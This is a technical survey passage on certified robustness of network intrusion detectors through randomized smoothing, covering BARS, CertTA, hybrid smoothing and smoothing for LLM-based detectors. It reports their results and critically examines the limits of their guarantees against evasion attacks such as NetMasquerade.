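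BARS finds the weights in two stages. It first adjusts the noise so that noisy copies gather near the decision boundary, reducing the noise when copies are misclassified and increasing it when they are classified correctly. An extra term in this stage favours large weights. In the second stage, BARS increases all the weights together until the average certified radius stops growing. A second version, BARS-G, also changes the shape of the noise distribution.

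Wang and colleagues tested three traffic analysers with 10,000 noisy copies per input. Kitsune detects anomalies, CADE detects traffic unlike any known class, and ACID sorts flows into known classes. Kitsune's data came from a network of internet-connected devices, while the other two used IDS2018, a dataset from a large test network. The table gives the average radius over all features and inputs, counting wrong labels as zero, and the time per input on a server with one graphics card.

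| Analyser and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS-L | BARS-G | Time, BARS-L | Time, BARS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai data | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 | 14 ms | 20 ms |
| Kitsune, SSDP flood data | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 | 14 ms | 20 ms |
| CADE, ordinary flows | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.6 ms | 1.1 ms |
| ACID, ordinary flows | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 | 3.0 ms | 3.5 ms |
| ACID, DDoS flows | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 | 3.5 ms | 3.8 ms |

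(BARS-G is the version with a single noise distribution per feature.)

The average radius overstates the robustness of stretched regions. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.55, yet a change of only 0.2 in the first feature falls outside the region. A method can therefore raise its average by stretching the region along features that the classifier barely uses. Wang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy, and BARS again outperforms the other methods, but those curves use the same average.

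A more serious problem with BARS-G is that its theorem guarantees the same label for x and x + δ only if the noise added to x + δ follows a different distribution from the noise added to x, one that depends on δ. A defender who receives an altered flow doesn't know δ and so can't draw this noise. BARS-L avoids this problem by using the same distribution for both, so its smaller radii are safer to rely on.

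For CADE and ACID, Wang and colleagues also fit separate noise for each class of traffic. When a detector is in operation, the class isn't known in advance. If the detector selected the noise using an initial prediction of the class, an attacker might change that prediction, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting change of noise.

Kitsune processes individual packets, so at 14 milliseconds per input it can handle only about 70 packets per second. ACID processes whole flows and could handle about 330 flows per second with BARS-L, fewer than the 500 that a data-centre server receives. Using 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 would reduce the work by about 90%, but it lowered BARS-G's average radius by 16% to 43%, depending on the analyser and traffic.

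Wang and colleagues report that BARS takes 99% less time than complete (exact) verification. On Kitsune's Mirai data, two complete methods took 10 and 14 seconds per packet, but those times apparently include 100 runs with different budgets to find the largest safe one. An operator checking one fixed budget would need only one run. CROWN-IBP, a faster conservative method, would then take about 2 milliseconds per packet, less than BARS, and CROWN-IBP's proofs have no statistical error. Its average radius on this data was 0.281, above that of ordinary smoothing but below that of BARS-L. It couldn't handle ACID, which contains sine functions for which the method has no suitable bounds.

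Training on the fitted noise can also improve a detector's ordinary performance. When Wang and colleagues retrained CADE this way, its false alarm rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9%, and it still missed none of the new attack class. Retraining with ordinary smoothing noise reduced the rate only to 2.7%.

### How NetMasquerade got past BARS

In tests by Liu and colleagues, NetMasquerade also evaded BARS, most likely because the inserted packets and changed delays moved the features outside the certified region.

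Adding a single packet can change a flow's features by more than ordinary smoothing can certify. For example, a detector might use the largest packet size as a feature, scaled so that 1,500 bytes equals 1. Adding one dummy packet of 1,400 bytes to a flow of 20 packets of 100 bytes each raises this feature from 0.07 to 0.93, a change of 0.87. Ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 200 copies can't certify a radius above 0.46. NetMasquerade's limit of ten edits, though small in traffic space, therefore still allows a very large change in feature space.

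The attack therefore doesn't refute the certificate, which covers only changes within the radius. Contradicting it would require an altered flow that lies within the certified region of its own original and still receives a different label. Even then, a single case could be one of the errors that α allows. A high evasion rate alone shows only that the certified region is too small for this attacker.

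BARS doesn't certify inputs that Kitsune or CADE flags as unfamiliar, because Wang and colleagues consider them too far from the boundary to need it. With Kitsune, BARS certifies only that ordinary packets will still look ordinary after small changes. That protects against false alarms, but a malicious flow that an attacker wants to disguise has no certified radius.

Wang and colleagues suggest treating a small radius as a warning sign, since a flow that has only just crossed the boundary should have one. In their test on ACID with disguised botnet flows, BARS-L detected 91.8% of the flows and 98.2% of its alarms were correct, compared with 83.8% and 68.6% for ordinary smoothing. But an attacker who knows about the check can move the flow further from the boundary. NetMasquerade already moves flows towards the region where ordinary traffic clusters, so its disguised flows may have large radii.

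### Guarantees for changes to packets

One way to get a guarantee in traffic space is to calculate how far a permitted packet change could move each feature and then certify that distance. This works badly for features such as the largest packet size, which a single dummy packet can push to its maximum.

The alternative is to add the noise to the packets before the detector computes its features. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, so the classifier can include the feature calculation. The radius is then measured in bytes of padding or milliseconds of delay, and the guarantee within that radius holds even if one change to a packet alters several features.

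Certifying robustness to inserted packets requires a different kind of randomness. If a flow alternates between packets of 100 and 1,400 bytes, adding a 100-byte packet at the front shifts all the others, so the size at every later position changes by 1,300 bytes. These changes are too large for any practical amount of Gaussian noise on the sizes to cover.

Randomly deleting packets can help certify a classifier against inserted packets. Suppose the defender deletes each packet with probability d before classifying the flow, repeats this many times, and finds that the correct label gets a share p of the votes. If the attacker inserts k packets, all of them disappear with probability dᵏ, and what remains looks like the original flow after random deletion. The correct label therefore gets at least dᵏ · p of the votes. With d = 0.9 and p = 0.98, it keeps its majority for up to six inserted packets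 (0.9⁶ · 0.98 = 0.52).

Covering the ten insertions that NetMasquerade may make would require a d of about 0.94. The classifier would then have to recognise an attack in a 100-packet flow from an average of about six remaining packets.

An attacker can also combine insertion with padding or delay. If the defender both deletes packets and adds Gaussian noise to the rest, the correct label keeps its majority whenever

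dᵏ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) > ½

With the same d and p, the defender can certify padding of up to about 2.05σ if the attacker inserts nothing, but only 1.57σ if the attacker inserts three packets. Separate certificates for insertion and padding would be misleading, because six inserted packets are safe on their own and so is padding of 2σ, but the guaranteed share of votes drops to 28% when the attacker does both.

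Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, present what they describe as the first certified defence for traffic analysis against such combined changes. Its random copies imitate what an attacker can do, including padding, delays and inserted packets, and it derives one certified region for all of them. (The formula above is a simpler illustration of the idea, not CertTA's own.)

Yan and colleagues tested six traffic classifiers on two datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23. The classifiers range from traditional ones based on flow statistics to two pretrained transformers, YaTC and TrafficFormer. They used three attacks: Amoeba, Prism and Blanket (called BAP in the PANTS study). They compared CertTA with ordinary smoothing, BARS and RS-Del, which is based on random deletion. They report that CertTA gave significantly stronger guarantees under attack, with very little loss of performance on unaltered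 traffic.

This kind of guarantee suits an attacker like NetMasquerade, but Yan and colleagues didn't test CertTA against it. Like any certificate, CertTA's covers only changes up to a certain size, so they combined it with an anomaly detector, since larger changes risk making a flow look abnormal. They report consistently high defence rates at different attack strengths. NetMasquerade would be a harder test of this combination, because its larger changes are meant to make a flow look more normal.

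Combined changes are also a problem outside traffic classification. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study models that take several kinds of input, where an attacker can change continuous and discrete parts at the same time. They derive a single certificate by analysing the worst case for both kinds of noise together. For traffic, packet sizes and delays could be the continuous part and inserted packets the discrete part, but someone would still have to adapt the method to sequences that change length.

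### Smoothing for language-model intrusion detection

Some recent intrusion detectors write a flow's features out as text and ask a language model to classify the flow. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (July 2026) certified the robustness of two such detectors, based on the eight-billion-parameter models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Li divides the features into three groups. Attackers directly control some, such as the ports, TCP flags and sizes of their own packets. They only indirectly influence others, such as timing averages that also depend on the server. They cannot control the rest, including the number of bytes the server sends back. The method adds noise only to the directly controlled features, and its guarantee covers only changes to those.

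Li used 200 copies per flow, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column of the table gives certified accuracy at a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in every directly controlled feature.

| Dataset | Directly controlled features | Model | Accuracy without attack | Certified at radius 0.05 | Certified for 0.05 in every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | LLaMA3 | 82% | 76% | 69.4% |
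| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | Qwen3 | 79% | 68% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | LLaMA3 | 88% | 82% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | Qwen3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | LLaMA3 | 36% | 4% | 3.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | Qwen3 | 42% | 10% | 3.6% |

Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on CIC-IDS-2018, where the models reached about 84% before Li trained them on noise. That training was essential, because without it the models' certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 14% and 21% on this dataset, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Li normally added two noisy copies of each training flow. This failed on RT-IoT2022, but adding four copies raised certified accuracy to 76% for LLaMA3 and 69% for Qwen3.

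Li's headline comparison overstates the benefit of restricting noise to certain features. The LLaMA3 detector's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 was 76% with restricted noise and 4% with noise in every feature, but the detector had not been trained on noise in the other features. Restricting the noise gave an advantage of 4 to 19 percentage points over models trained on noise in every feature. Noise in randomly chosen features worked about as well as noise in the directly controlled ones, though a guarantee for random features is of little use against a real attacker.

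Stronger noise increased the radius much more cheaply than extra copies would have. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 doubled the median radius from 0.456 to 0.958, while accuracy without an attack fell from 82% to 78%. (Li gives the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 as 0.453, but the 0.456 in the results fits the formula.)

Qwen3's score on HIKARI-2021 stayed at 100% even with σ = 1, although noise that strong should destroy much of the information in the 25 features the attacker directly controls. The model probably classifies these flows mainly from the other 57 features, some of which the attacker can influence indirectly, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

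The theorem requires all features outside the directly controlled group to stay exactly the same, but real packet changes rarely allow that. Delaying a packet changes both the timing features the attacker directly controls and the averages for the whole flow. Adding a packet changes the packet count and may change the flow rate. Either change, however small, can fall outside the guarantee. Li acknowledges that features depend on one another and argues that this makes the certificate conservative, but that argument holds only within the directly controlled group.

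Some simple changes are also too large to certify. Li encodes a TCP flag as 0 or 1, so switching one flag is a change of length 1, more than twice the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at σ = 0.25. Li notes that an attacker limited to the certified radius can't switch a flag. A real attacker has no such limit and can set the flags on their own packets.

### How far provable methods scale

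Smoothing now works on much larger models than other provable methods do, because it needs only the labels a model outputs. Li notes that verification methods based on a network's internal calculations have not scaled to models with billions of parameters. Smoothing is therefore the obvious choice for language-model detectors, though those older methods remain competitive for small networks like Kitsune's.

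Computing time hasn't scaled as well. Li reports one to two hours for each combination of model and dataset, covering three noise levels and 120 to 168 flows. If that time covers only the traffic-aware certificates, each certificate took roughly 7 to 20 seconds. One high-end graphics card could then certify 180 to 500 flows an hour. The upper figure is about as many flows as a data-centre server receives in a second. With 100,000 copies instead of 200, a single flow would take about one to two and a half hours.

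The tests are also small. LLaMA3's 76% on CIC-IDS-2018 comes from 160 flows, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 82%. Li tested equal numbers of flows from almost every class, so the figures don't measure how many false alarms the detectors would raise on a network where attacks are rare.

Operators can avoid the time problem by certifying a sample of flows before deployment and using the results to choose between detectors. Wang and colleagues did this for versions of Kitsune that combine different numbers of small neural networks. They set the alarm thresholds so that every version had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of about 0.98. The average radius was 0.46 for the version with 32 networks and 4.55 for the version with two, a tenfold difference that a comparison of detection performance alone would have missed. However, they also found that versions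 with few networks fit the details of the traffic less closely.
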